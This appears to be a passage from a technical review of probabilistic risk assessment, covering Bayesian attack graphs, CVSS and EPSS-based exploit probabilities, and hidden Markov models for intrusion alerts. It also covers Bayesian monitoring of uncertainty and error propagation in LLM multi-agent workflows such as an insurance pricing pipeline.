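The 2012 paper applies the model to a test network of eight hosts in two subnets. The web, mail and DNS servers face the internet. A database server, office desktops, an administrator's machine and a gateway for remote employees are behind a firewall. These hosts have 13 known flaws, which combine into about 20 attack scenarios. In two scenarios, an attacker goes through an internet-facing server to reach a machine behind the firewall.

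Poolsappasit and colleagues give each node a gain G if it stays safe and a loss L if an attacker compromises it. If P is the probability of compromise, the node's expected value is (1 − P) × G − P × L, and the network's value is the sum over all nodes. Without any new defences, that sum is a gain of 622.0 units. Two hypothetical incidents on the mail server raise most of the probabilities, with a large increase for the administrator's machine, and turn the gain into a loss of 398.17 units. The gains and losses are invented for the demonstration, so these results illustrate the method but don't measure how dangerous such incidents would be.

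The researchers then consider 13 countermeasures, or controls. Some of them, evaluated one at a time before the incidents, look like this:

| Control | Cost | Expected gain with this control alone | Net benefit over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the remote-login program (OpenSSH) | 63 | 1,407.89 | 722.89 |
| Apply a Microsoft workaround | 14 | 1,202.45 | 566.45 |
| Filter external traffic | 70 | 1,208.84 | 516.84 |
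| Limit DNS access | 53 | 1,000.65 | 325.65 |
| Disable port scanning | 11 | 875.44 | 242.44 |
| Apply a second workaround (MS09-004) | 31 | 861.10 | 208.10 |
| Use a different mail protocol (POP3) | 153 | 704.67 | −70.33 |

An administrator with a budget of 200 might buy the first four controls, which cost exactly 200 and have an expected gain of 2,673.96. Replacing the DNS limit with the port-scan control and the second workaround lowers the total cost to 189 and raises the expected gain to 2,809.28. An administrator who ranks the controls one by one would miss this, because their effects can overlap or reinforce each other. Filtering traffic and disabling port scans together gain less than the sum of their separate gains, while a firewall and the first workaround together gain more.

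Thirteen controls allow 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. Poolsappasit and colleagues search them with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random plans, keeps the better ones, and recombines and alters them over 50 generations. It produces a set of plans that no other plan beats on both cost and expected gain, and the administrator chooses from these. One run evaluates up to 2,600 plans, and the researchers repeated each run five times, so with only 13 controls they could have tried every plan for less effort. The algorithm becomes worthwhile on larger problems, since thirty controls would allow more than a billion combinations.

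The search after the two incidents found lower gains because some of the damage was already done, but it recommended much the same plans as before. Poolsappasit and colleagues welcome this because the administrator can keep earlier investments. The result also shows that a risk figure can change a great deal without changing the best decision. Most of these controls are patches and filters that a well-run network would have anyway. An updated probability matters more for a choice such as disconnecting the mail server, which is too disruptive to do without a reason.

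### Exact and approximate calculation

A Bayesian network assigns a probability to every combination of true and false nodes. The most direct way to update it is to list all the combinations, discard those that contradict the evidence and add up the probabilities of the rest. The three-node chain has eight combinations, and every extra node doubles the number. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that the full table for 40 nodes would take up 8,192 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The 2012 program used this method, and its designers acknowledged that it slows decisions during an attack and doesn't scale to large networks.

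Most of that table is unnecessary. In a chain of 40 nodes, each node depends only on the one before it, so 39 tables of four entries each contain all the information in 1,248 bytes. An alert in the middle changes the neighbouring tables, which change their neighbours in turn, until the update reaches both ends.

Routes that split and meet again make this harder. On the file-transfer server, the two flaws share a cause, the remote attacker, so evidence that somebody exploited one makes it more likely that the other was exploited too. The formula in the 2012 paper's worked example leaves out this connection. It gives the right answer of 0.81 for the login flaw, because that flaw always leads to full control. For the file-transfer flaw, it would also give 0.81, but the correct value is 0.88. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue more generally that the paper's method of passing evidence forwards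 and backwards is valid only for chains. The formula's error does not necessarily affect the results for the test network, since a brute-force calculation over all combinations would avoid it.

The junction-tree algorithm, which Muñoz-González and colleagues propose instead, gives exact answers on any acyclic graph. It puts the nodes into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. For the file-transfer server, one group would contain the attacker and the two flaws, and the other the two flaws and the server. Neighbouring groups exchange messages, which are small tables covering the nodes the groups share. The message here covers both flaws jointly, so it preserves the connection between them. When new evidence arrives, the algorithm recalculates the messages but keeps the tree.

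The time and memory a junction tree needs depend mainly on its largest group of nodes, because each extra node in a group doubles the group's table. In random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, the largest group had 14 nodes on average, and its table needed only an eighth of a megabyte. The whole calculation took less than a second, while variable elimination, an older exact method that starts again for every node, took almost 1,000 seconds on the same graphs. Real networks often consist of subnets with few connections between them, which keeps the groups small. On graphs of up to 1,000 nodes in clusters of 10, updating the junction tree with new evidence took less than a second.

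Densely connected graphs are still a problem for the junction tree. On a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the same team could run it on random graphs of up to 120 nodes when each node had at most three parents, but only up to 80 nodes when each had at most four. For larger graphs, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) tests loopy belief propagation. This algorithm skips the grouping and passes messages directly between each node and the tables that involve it. Where routes split and meet again, some evidence can travel around the loop and be counted twice, so the answer is approximate. The algorithm repeats the exchange until the probabilities stop changing. They are not guaranteed to stop, but they did in all of the team's experiments, in fewer than 15 rounds on average.

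The running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, reaching about 60 seconds for 3,000 nodes on a standard laptop. The typical error (the root mean squared difference from the exact probabilities) was mostly below 0.03 on random graphs of 40 nodes and always below 0.04 on clustered graphs of 100. Those graphs were small enough for the junction tree to compute the exact probabilities, so the accuracy at 3,000 nodes is an extrapolation. The error was already about 0.05 after five rounds, so a defender could start planning before the calculation finished.

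Whether such errors matter depends on how large the true probability is. In the 2016 paper's example of a small company, the approximate probability for the database is 80.5% and the exact one is 79.9%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. An alert on the mail server raises the exact probability to 84.8%, and patching the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database cuts it to 24.2%. But an error of 3 percentage points on a true probability of 1% could quadruple the estimate of expected loss.

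A one-minute calculation is fast enough against the intruder in the earlier example, who needed 40 minutes to reach the customer records. However, these timings don't include checking the evidence. The 2016 paper gives formulas that include an error rate for the alert system, but its experiments assume no false alarms. Muñoz-González and colleagues recognise that false alarms are usually very common and expect other software or analysts to filter them out first. That filtering could take far longer than the calculation.

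### Attacks that can go in circles

An attacker who controls either of two office computers can often use it to attack the other. The attack graph then has an edge in each direction, which makes a cycle, and a Bayesian network cannot contain cycles. The network's tables give each node's probability in terms of its parents, so the calculation has to start at a node without parents and work outwards. That is impossible here because each computer's probability depends on the other's.

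Repeating the calculation until the numbers settle doesn't solve this, because each computer's probability then includes attacks that began on that same computer and came back to it. Suppose an outsider can take either computer directly with probability 0.1, and can get from one to the other with probability 0.8. The outsider takes the first computer directly with probability 0.1, or only through the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, for a total of about 0.17. Repeatedly feeding each computer's probability into the other's OR table makes both figures settle at about 0.36.

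Poolsappasit and colleagues disregard cycles, arguing that an attacker gains nothing by returning to a machine they already control. This is true of any particular attack, but the defender doesn't know which computer will be compromised first. Deleting the edge from the second computer to the first would lower the first one's probability of compromise from 0.17 to 0.10. Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues (2016) object in *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* that earlier models arbitrarily delete possible attack steps in this way.

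Their own model keeps every route by recording the path the attacker took to each machine. It has separate nodes for "machine 3 by way of 1 and 2" and "machine 3 by way of 4", rather than one node for "the attacker controls machine 3". A route may not visit the same machine twice, so it cannot form a cycle. These nodes form a tree, and the model has one tree for each machine where an attack might start. It also has a node for each sensor, with rates for false alarms and missed attacks, much like the detector in the worked chain. A sensor that raises no alarm therefore lowers the estimated probability of an attack.

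The number of routes grows very quickly. If each of 70 machines could attack all the others, a single starting point would have 314,364 three-step routes. Aguessy and colleagues therefore limit route length, to three steps in their main example. The limit does little harm while the sensors work, because each machine also starts its own tree. But if an attacker takes three or more undetected steps between two alerts, the model treats the alerts as unrelated. On simulated networks of up to 70 machines with about 2,000 flaws, building the model and updating it after a seven-step attack took less than 90 seconds on a laptop. The researchers had considered about a minute a good target.

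In those simulations, every compromised machine ended up with a probability of compromise above 0.5 and every healthy one below it, when the sensors made no mistakes. This tests the calculation but not how well it handles bad alerts. The published figure for a machine is the probability of the most likely single route to it, not its total probability of compromise, so two independent routes that each succeed half the time would give 0.5 instead of 0.75.

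Cycles still appear in new work. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (September 2026) has one between a database server and an engineering workstation.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these calculations start from the probability that an exploit works, which is derived from CVSS ratings that measure difficulty rather than frequency. The ratings also give no basis for deciding whether a probability of 0.86 is per attempt, per attacker or per month.

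Researchers don't agree on how to convert a CVSS score into a probability. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide the exploitability part of the score by ten and lower the maximum from 1 to 0.95, since no exploit is certain to work. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides the whole score by ten, so that 8.8 becomes 0.88. The whole score includes the damage an attack would do, so more damaging flaws appear more likely to be exploited. An expected loss calculated from this probability therefore counts the damage twice.

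The choice can change the results greatly. For example, some flaws give attackers complete control and are easy to exploit over the network without an account, but only if a victim clicks on something. CVSS version 3 scores such a flaw 8.8 overall and 2.8 for exploitability. A route with three of these steps has a probability of 0.68 if the overall score is divided by ten, and 0.02 if the exploitability score is. Changing the CVSS version has a similar effect. The exploitability score goes up to 10 in version 2 but only to 3.89 in version 3, so dividing the version 3 score by ten would mean that no exploit could work more than 39% of the time.

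Another flaw in the 2012 rule is that it counts the difficulty of gaining access to a machine twice. It gives an exploit that requires this access a probability of only 0.39, even though the attacker reaches that step in the graph only after gaining access. Aguessy and colleagues avoid this by using the attacker's location to draw the graph and only the remaining components to estimate the probability of success.

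Defenders of CVSS mostly accept that it is a rough guide. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it for lack of better indicators, and in 2016 they added that administrators mainly need to know which threats to deal with first, so the exact values matter less. Aguessy and colleagues offer some support for this. On a real network of 11 virtual machines, they varied their model's general settings, such as the sensors' error rates and the chance that an attacker tries another step. Several settings changed the probabilities, but only one, the probability that an attack starts from an internal machine, changed the order in which the machines ranked.

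Ranking individual flaws correctly doesn't guarantee that routes are ranked correctly, though. Suppose one route has a single step with probability 0.5 and another has three steps with probability 0.9 each. The longer route looks more dangerous, at 0.73. But if the true probabilities are all half as large, the shorter route is more dangerous, at 0.25 compared with 0.09. A correct ranking also isn't enough to decide whether to disconnect a server.

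Data on actual attacks could provide a better basis. EPSS makes its 30-day forecasts with a machine-learning model that uses records of exploitation activity and the characteristics of each flaw. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates daily and released version 4 of the model in March 2025. Anyone with the data can check the estimates because they refer to a definite event and period. For example, about one in ten flaws with an estimate of 10% should see an exploitation attempt within 30 days.

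*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study on Siemens* (2026) uses EPSS in place of CVSS on an industrial design for water treatment plants. It multiplies the estimates along each route and then calculates the chance that at least one route succeeds. It rates several network devices as almost certain to be exploited because many high-probability routes lead to them. Combining routes this way is correct only if they are independent. If four routes all relied on the same flaw, with an estimate of 0.5, the formula would give 0.94, but the probability should stay at 0.5 if the exploit works on either all four or none.

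EPSS estimates the chance that somebody in the world will try to exploit a flaw, whereas the graph's tables require the chance that an attacker who has reached the web server can take the database. An obscure database flaw might have an EPSS estimate of 0.02 and still work nearly every time for an intruder who has a suitable exploit. Attackers may also try a popular flaw every day and fail on any network with a good firewall. Exercises like Sommestad and Sandström's could help estimate the chance of success if the organisers recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones.

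A system's own behaviour is another source of evidence. *Dynamic Risk Assessment by Bayesian Attack Graphs and Process Mining*, published in April 2026, presents a method that monitors network traffic for signs that somebody is exploiting a known flaw. It characterises malicious traffic using process mining, which reconstructs the typical sequence of steps in an activity from a log of events. It then uses the result to update the conditional probability tables of a Bayesian attack graph. The researchers tested the method on several machines on different subnets, using ordinary traffic and simulated attacks on the machines' known flaws. They report that it detects exploitation effectively. However, simulated attacks on known flaws are easier to recognise than a real attacker who changes methods.

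Updating the tables is different from registering an alert. In the worked chain, suppose suspicious traffic from the web server to the database leads to a table update that raises the probability of that step from 0.5 to 0.9. The database's probability rises from 0.21 to 0.38, but the web server's stays at 0.42, even though the traffic suggests that an attacker already controls it. An alert node attached to the step would raise both probabilities. Changing the table and also registering an alert for the same traffic would count the evidence twice.

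## Bayesian networks for AI agents: an insurance workflow with four agents

A Bayesian network for AI agents needs a probability for each stage of their work, and no catalogue like CVSS supplies one. The language model itself is a possible source, because before writing each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) turns these probabilities into a running estimate of whether a team of agents will complete its task successfully.

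The four agents predict how many claims an insurer's customers will make, which helps the insurer set prices. One agent cleans the customer records, a second builds a predictive model, and a third reviews the work of both. The fourth explains the model and checks whether its predictions are fair to groups such as older drivers. The agents communicate only through a central hub, which can send work back for revision or stop the process. A failure here leads to unfair or unprofitable prices rather than a break-in, but the monitoring problem is much the same because an early mistake can pass through later stages that each look routine.

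### From token probabilities to a workflow score

Suppose an agent writes a reply of four tokens, to which the model had assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6. Their product, 0.41, is the probability of the whole reply. A reply of eight tokens with the same mix would have a probability of only 0.17, so the product penalises length. Custers and Aslansefat therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the average back:

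q = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L]

Here L is the number of tokens. Both replies now get a q of 0.80.

This number measures how predictable the wording was to the model. It doesn't measure whether the work is right, since a model can give high probability to a fluent wrong answer. Custers and Aslansefat therefore pass q through a calibration function meant to turn it into the probability that the stage succeeded. They estimate the function from validation runs but don't report its form or how well it fits.

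The calibrated confidences then go into a Bayesian network with a node for each stage. The last node represents the whole workflow and has three parents: the model, the review of the model, and the explanation. Its conditional probability table approximates an AND gate, so the workflow succeeds with probability 0.99 if all three parents succeeded and 0.01 otherwise.

If the three parents each succeeded independently with probability 0.8, all three would succeed with probability 0.512. The workflow's score would be 0.99 × 0.512 + 0.01 × 0.488, or about 0.51. In Custers and Aslansefat's example, most stages have a confidence of around 80% and the final score is 55%.

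Simple multiplication explains most of the results. For each of the study's three small open models, putting the average scores of the modelling, reviewing and explanation agents through the AND table, as if they were independent, gives a figure close to the reported workflow average. The calculated and reported figures are 0.72 and 0.73 for Llama 2 7B, 0.57 and 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.59 and 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B.

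With the AND table, adding a second reviewer also lowers the workflow's score, even though a second review should make it harder for a faulty model to get through. The review counts as one more condition to meet, so a reviewer with a confidence of 0.85 reduces a score of 0.55 to about 0.47.

### Temperature changes the score

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. Custers and Aslansefat varied it to see how uncertainty spreads through the network:

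| Temperature | Probability that the workflow succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.2 for all agents | 87.1% |
| 0.2 for data preparation and modelling, 0.7 for reviewing and explanation | 69.0% |
| 0.7 for all agents (the default) | 59.2% |
| 1.2 for the explanation agent, 0.7 for the others | 42.8% |

A single erratic agent lowers the score for the whole workflow, as the AND table implies. But the score rises at low temperatures largely because of how it is calculated. A model that mostly picks its most likely tokens will have a high average token probability whether or not its output is correct. If it misreads a column of the customer records, it will probably do so in nearly the same words on every run, and score well each time. Custers and Aslansefat don't report how often the workflow succeeded at each temperature, so the scenarios are not evidence that 87.1% of low-temperature runs would succeed.

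### The score on corrupted data

In a better test from the same study, Custers and Aslansefat ran the workflow ten times per model on the original data, and also on 20 datasets they had deliberately corrupted, for example by deleting values, adding rows or altering the number of claims.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workflow score, original data | 0.7345 | 0.5506 | 0.6012 |
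| Mean workflow score, corrupted data | 0.7342 | 0.5573 | 0.5833 |
| Prediction error, original data | 0.8856 | 0.8839 | 0.8671 |
| Prediction error, corrupted data | 1.0655 | 1.0728 | 1.0157 |
| Share of corruptions that the agents detected | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The prediction error rose by 17% to 21%, although some of that increase came from the altered data rather than from worse work by the agents. The workflow score barely changed, and for Llama 3.1 it rose slightly. Llama 2 had the highest score, but it was also the worst at detecting errors and the most likely to approve the work.

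Custers and Aslansefat call this score "workflow certainty" in their text and "workflow uncertainty" in their table of results. It is a probability of success, so a higher score means more certainty. Llama 2 was the most certain of the three models, although the table's label implies that it was the least certain.

They also list a score for each corrupted dataset. These scores average 0.5833, which matches Qwen's mean, and four of the 20 are higher than Qwen's average on the original data. Two of those four come from the datasets with the largest shifts in the average number of claims, the quantity the insurer wants to predict. The lowest score, 0.5536, comes from a dataset whose main change was 25% more rows. An alarm that triggers below 0.58 would flag nine of the 20 datasets but miss the two with the largest shifts in claims.

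If corrupted and clean data produce the same scores, then by Bayes' rule a score does not change the insurer's estimated chance of an error. The score may still contain some information, because averages can hide differences in spread and there were only ten clean runs. But these results give little reason to rely on it.

A plausible explanation is that agents that overlook the corruption have no reason to write hesitantly, and agents that notice it can still describe it fluently. "The data are sound" and "the data have a serious fault" may have equally high token probabilities, so a score built from those probabilities can fail to distinguish the two verdicts.

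The reviewer's verdict itself would be better evidence. Suppose one dataset in ten is corrupt and a reviewer wrongly objects to 20% of clean ones. If the reviewer detects 90% of corruptions, as the Qwen agents did, an objection raises the probability of corruption from 10% to 33%, and an approval lowers it to 1.4%. With Llama 2's detection rate of 45%, an approval lowers it only to 7.1%. The 20% is an assumption, because Custers and Aslansefat report no false-alarm rate for the agents' objections. They say Llama 3.1 and Qwen added critical notes more often than Llama 2, which could mean better judgement or just a greater tendency to object.

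Custers and Aslansefat describe their network as a monitor of uncertainty, not as proof that the output is correct. They suggest sending runs with unusual scores to a person for review, which might catch an agent that starts producing incoherent text. An insurer would also need to catch coherent analyses of bad data, but the score did poorly at detecting those.

### Estimating the risk that agents pass on

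An AND table treats every failed stage as fatal, but one agent can correct another's mistake. It can also reject a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a method called IE-Prop that allows for both. Its estimate of the risk that an agent's answer is wrong combines evidence about that agent with evidence about the messages it received. For an agent with one sender, the formula is:

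risk = σ[b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁]

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. The term b is the evidence from the receiving agent alone, such as its token probabilities, and r is the estimated risk that the sender was wrong. The exchange changes the receiver's log-odds of error by d₀ if the sender was right and by d₁ if the sender was wrong. A small neural network estimates d₀ and d₁ from the question, the agents' roles and the text of both messages.

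Suppose b is −1, which alone gives a risk of 27%. The sender's risk is 0.8, and the receiver has copied the sender's answer, so d₀ = −0.5 and d₁ = 1.5. The receiver's risk is then σ(−1 − 0.1 + 1.2) = σ(0.1), or about 52%. If the text suggests instead that the receiver found and fixed a mistake, d₁ might be −1, which would lower the risk to 13%. The calculation starts with the first agent and works forward, using each agent's result as the r for the next.

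Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and general questions (WebQA). The agents worked in a sequence, in a fully connected group where each agent read all earlier answers, or in a hierarchy where the last agent summarised the others' independent answers. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

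One of the baselines uses only the final agent's token probabilities, averaged in the same way as in the insurance workflow. Another is PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method in which an agent that rejects a bad message can inherit less risk, but a riskier sender can never make the receiver safer. These are the results for the hierarchy when all the methods start from token probabilities:

| Questions and model size (Qwen3) | Final agent's token probabilities | PropUQ-MAS | IE-Prop |
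|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.759 |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 0.568 | 0.725 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 0.749 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Medicine, 0.6 billion | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.490 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.700 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.772 |

Token probabilities alone were weak evidence of error, though somewhat better for the largest model. When the smallest model worked through mathematics problems in sequence, PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.382, meaning it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones.

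Ganguly and colleagues also compared IE-Prop with a baseline that is harder to beat, which uses the final agent's answer but none of the messages it received. IE-Prop did better in 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medicine, and the average gain was about 0.05. It also beat a version that learned from the messages without separating right senders from wrong ones in all 54 comparisons, by about 0.02 on average. Carrying risk forward from earlier agents, instead of using only the sender's own signal, raised the average score for sequences from 0.631 to 0.655. PropUQ-MAS still scored higher in some comparisons that used the largest model.

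The formula can rank answers usefully without reliably identifying which agent caused an error. Ganguly and colleagues checked whether d₀ and d₁ corresponded to right and wrong senders by giving the trained model the true labels, then the reversed labels. In the hierarchy, the reversed labels produced the better ranking, by 0.283. Extra training on the true labels fixed this but barely changed the accuracy of the deployed method.

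IE-Prop's main limit for live monitoring is that it needs the receiver's message, so it can't warn before an agent has written its answer. It could in principle run before anyone acts on that answer, but Ganguly and colleagues tested it only on completed runs. AUROC measures only how well a method ranks answers, so IE-Prop's output is best used as a risk score for deciding which answer to check first.

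### CENTRY: hidden risks in data, hardware and model

An operator who knows that an answer is probably wrong still needs to know what to repair. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes inferring the source of the risk from an AI system's inputs and outputs, without access to its inner workings. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same set of variables at each time step. One hidden state follows the conversation from moment to moment, and three others change slowly and represent risks from the data, the hardware and the AI model.

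At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happened, updates the hidden states and chooses an intervention. It measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the interaction that occurred. Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise is not the same as risk, since an unexpected reply may be harmless and a harmful one may be routine. CENTRY therefore bases its choice of intervention on a separate risk rating for each of the three sources.

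One example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious reply, but the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The surprise is −log 0.04 = 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5. CENTRY then rates the data risk at 0.977, the hardware risk at 0.011 and the model risk at 0.036. Because the data risk exceeds 0.90, CENTRY disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that the data risk will fall to 0.02.

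Banerjee and Raju make clear that all of these numbers are assumptions. They choose the hidden-state distributions that produce the ratings and the equation that makes the intervention work. The example shows how the calculation would proceed, but it is not evidence that a program could determine from one overconfident reply whether a bad source or a bad model caused it.

The theorems hold if their assumptions do, and Banerjee and Raju warn that many of those assumptions need checking in each deployment. One theorem covers a fixed number of steps. If the estimated probabilities of exceeding the three risk budgets are accurate to within a known margin, and the interventions keep those probabilities low enough, the whole system stays within all three budgets with a chosen probability.

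A 95% guarantee over ten steps allows a total failure probability of 0.05. Dividing this evenly among the 30 combinations of risk and step gives each one 0.05 ÷ 30, or about 1 in 600. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 independent cases with no failures. Someone would also have to establish the true risk in each case, which CENTRY treats as hidden.

Other theorems assume a large part of what an operator would want to know:

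- The risk ratings converge on the true risks if, among other conditions, the estimated hidden states converge on the true hidden states.
- CENTRY can tell the sources apart if each leaves a distinct trace in the observations. A wrong answer caused by a poor document may look just like one caused by a weak model.
- The expected delay before CENTRY detects a lasting change is bounded, but the proof assumes that the updating algorithm knows the new conditions from the moment they begin. In practice, discovering them is the detector's job.

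A bound on false alarms is easier to use, provided the estimates follow a bell curve around a stable average. With the threshold three standard deviations above that average, the bound is 0.56% per step. A system that updates every minute could therefore raise up to eight false alarms a day for each source of risk.

Banerjee and Raju also propose a sensible way to test the framework, by damaging one component at a time and checking whether its rating rises while the others stay the same. The corrupted insurance datasets tested a simpler score in this way, and that score barely changed.

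### Dependent agents, revisions and scarce data

Agents that run on the same language model are likely to miss the same errors, so a second reviewer may add as little as the second detector in the backup example. In an AND table, however, assuming independence can make a workflow look less reliable than it is. Three stages that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed with probability 0.51 if they are independent and 0.80 if they always succeed or fail together.

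IE-Prop has a similar problem because it adds up the effects of several senders using a separate risk for each. Ganguly and colleagues show that the possible error from this shortcut grows when the senders tend to be wrong together. The exact calculation takes little computation for three senders, but it doubles in size with each added sender, as the full table for an attack graph does with each added node.

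The insurance hub can return work for revision several times, which would create a cycle in the network. Custers and Aslansefat avoid this by using only the final accepted version of each stage, but the rejected versions are evidence too. Suppose one dataset in ten is corrupt, and a reviewer rejects work based on clean data 10% of the time and work based on corrupt data 60% of the time. The reviewer rejects three versions and accepts the fourth. If the four verdicts are independent, the probability that the data is corrupt is 91%. A calculation that includes only the final acceptance gives 5%. Repeated reviews by the same agent are not independent, so 91% is too high, but the three rejections should still raise the estimate above 5%.

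A dynamic Bayesian network, which Custers and Aslansefat leave to future work, could give each revision its own node without creating a cycle. But every extra node needs another probability table, and the existing tables already have little data to support them. The AND table has eight rows, and estimating them from data would require examples of unusual cases, such as a sound model with a failed explanation. Each language model in the study had only 30 runs. Even a simple success rate is uncertain with so few runs. For example, eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

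The tables may also need replacing when the agents change. On the same clean data, the average workflow score was 0.73 with one language model and 0.55 with another, so an alarm threshold set for the first would be wrong for the second. IE-Prop learns from past runs with known answers, which are easy to get for exam questions but not for an insurer that must wait for customers to make claims. Training on other kinds of question is only a partial substitute. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two of their question sets and tested it on the third, its AUROC ranged from 0.546 to 0.755, and in seven of nine comparisons it had no clear advantage over PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training.

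## Hidden Markov models: updating a machine's risk with every alert

The insurance workflow would need an extra node, with its own probability table, for every revision. A hidden Markov model avoids this by using the same tables at every step. It is a simple kind of dynamic Bayesian network, with one hidden state that changes over time and one observation per step. *Real-Time Risk Assessment with Network Sensors and Intrusion Detection Systems* (Årnes, Sallhammar and colleagues, 2005) applied the model to computer networks. *Using Hidden Markov Models to Evaluate the Risks of Intrusions* (Årnes, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) connected it to intrusion detectors and tested it.

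*Dynamic Risk Assessment in IT Environments* (Mirzaei, de Fuentes and González Manzano, 2018) analysed 27 methods. Hidden Markov models were the most common technique, used in ten of them.

### States, tables and costs

In the 2006 model, each machine is in one of four states:

- Good: nobody is attacking the machine.
- Probed: somebody is scanning it for weaknesses.
- Attacked: somebody is trying to break in.
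- Compromised: somebody has broken in.

The defender sees only the alerts, and the model uses two tables to infer the machine's state from them. The transition table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. The observation table gives the probability of each kind of alert, or of no alert, in each state, so it includes the detector's errors, which the Bayesian attack graph of Poolsappasit and colleagues left out.

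Each state also has a cost, and the machine's risk is the expected cost. In an example from the paper, a university's student database has costs of 0, 5, 20 and 50 for the four states, and a student's laptop has costs of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Suppose each machine is good with probability 0.8, probed with probability 0.15 and attacked with probability 0.05. The risk is then 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.75 for the database and 0.25 for the laptop.

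The network's risk is the sum of its machines' risks. The program sets each alert's priority to the higher of the risks of the two machines it involves, so an alert about the database ranks above the same alert about the laptop.

### Two alerts and a quiet step

The update, which statisticians call filtering, has two steps. The prediction step uses the transition table to work out where the machine may have moved since the last update:

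predicted(j) = Σᵢ previous(i) × T(i, j)

Here previous(i) is the last estimate for state i, and T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The correction step then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation y:

new(j) = predicted(j) × O(j, y) ÷ Σₖ [predicted(k) × O(k, y)]

O(j, y) is the probability of observing y in state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

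Suppose a machine has two states, safe and compromised. At each step, a safe machine becomes compromised with probability 0.01, and a compromised machine stays compromised. An alert appears with probability 0.05 if the machine is safe and 0.6 if it is compromised. Compromise costs 100, and the machine initially has a 0.01 probability of being compromised.

In the first step, the prediction raises the probability of compromise to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Then an alert arrives, and the correction gives:

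(0.0199 × 0.6) ÷ (0.0199 × 0.6 + 0.9801 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A second alert and then a quiet step continue the sequence:

| Step | Observation | Predicted probability of compromise | Corrected probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | Alert | 0.20 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 3 | No alert | 0.76 | 0.57 | 57 |

The second alert has a much larger effect than the first because it starts from a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.02. The model doesn't store the first alert, but the current probability reflects it.

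The risk is an estimate of whether the machine has been compromised, so it can fall in the third step even though a compromised machine in this example never recovers. A compromised machine is quiet in only 40% of steps and a safe one in 95%, so a quiet step is evidence that the two alerts were false. Each alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 12, and each quiet step multiplies them by about 0.42. Three quiet steps therefore roughly cancel one alert, and two more quiet steps after the third step would bring the risk back to 20.

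The base-rate problem remains. On a safe machine that has been quiet for some time, two false alerts in a row would push the risk to about 73. This happens to each machine about once every 420 steps, so on a network of 1,000 such machines it would happen to two or three at every step.

### A staged attack on 1,016 machines

Årnes and colleagues first tested their model on a public dataset from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT. It contains more than three hours of experimental traffic, during which an attacker breaks into three machines and uses them to flood an outside target. A separate file records what the attacker did and when. Snort, a network intrusion detector, supplied nearly all the 36,635 alerts, and two of the three machines also had their own detectors.

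The program updated the risk of 1,016 machines once per second and treated a second without alerts as an observation. Every machine had costs of 0, 25, 50 and 100. With these tables, a machine that has been quiet for a long time has a risk of 1.09. On a machine without its own detector, one alert that Snort's rules class as a successful break-in raises the risk to about 26. Another such alert one second later raises it to about 63, and a third raises it to about 90.

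| Time (seconds) | What the attacker did | Risk of the three machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500–1,920 | Scanned the network for live machines | Barely visible on two, invisible on the third |
| 2,880–3,480 | Looked for machines with a vulnerable administration program | A peak |
| 4,380–4,420 | Broke into the three machines | The maximum, 100 |
| 5,400 | Installed the flooding software | A peak |
| 7,620 | Launched the flood | The maximum, 100 |

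The risk reached its maximum during the break-in, almost 54 minutes before the flood. It had already risen about 25 minutes before the break-in, when the attacker searched for the vulnerable program, but that search also covered machines the attacker later left alone.

These results show that the model can follow an attack, but the designers set its tables by hand for this dataset and then checked the output against the record of the same attack. A fairer test would be to set the tables using one attack and try them on another.

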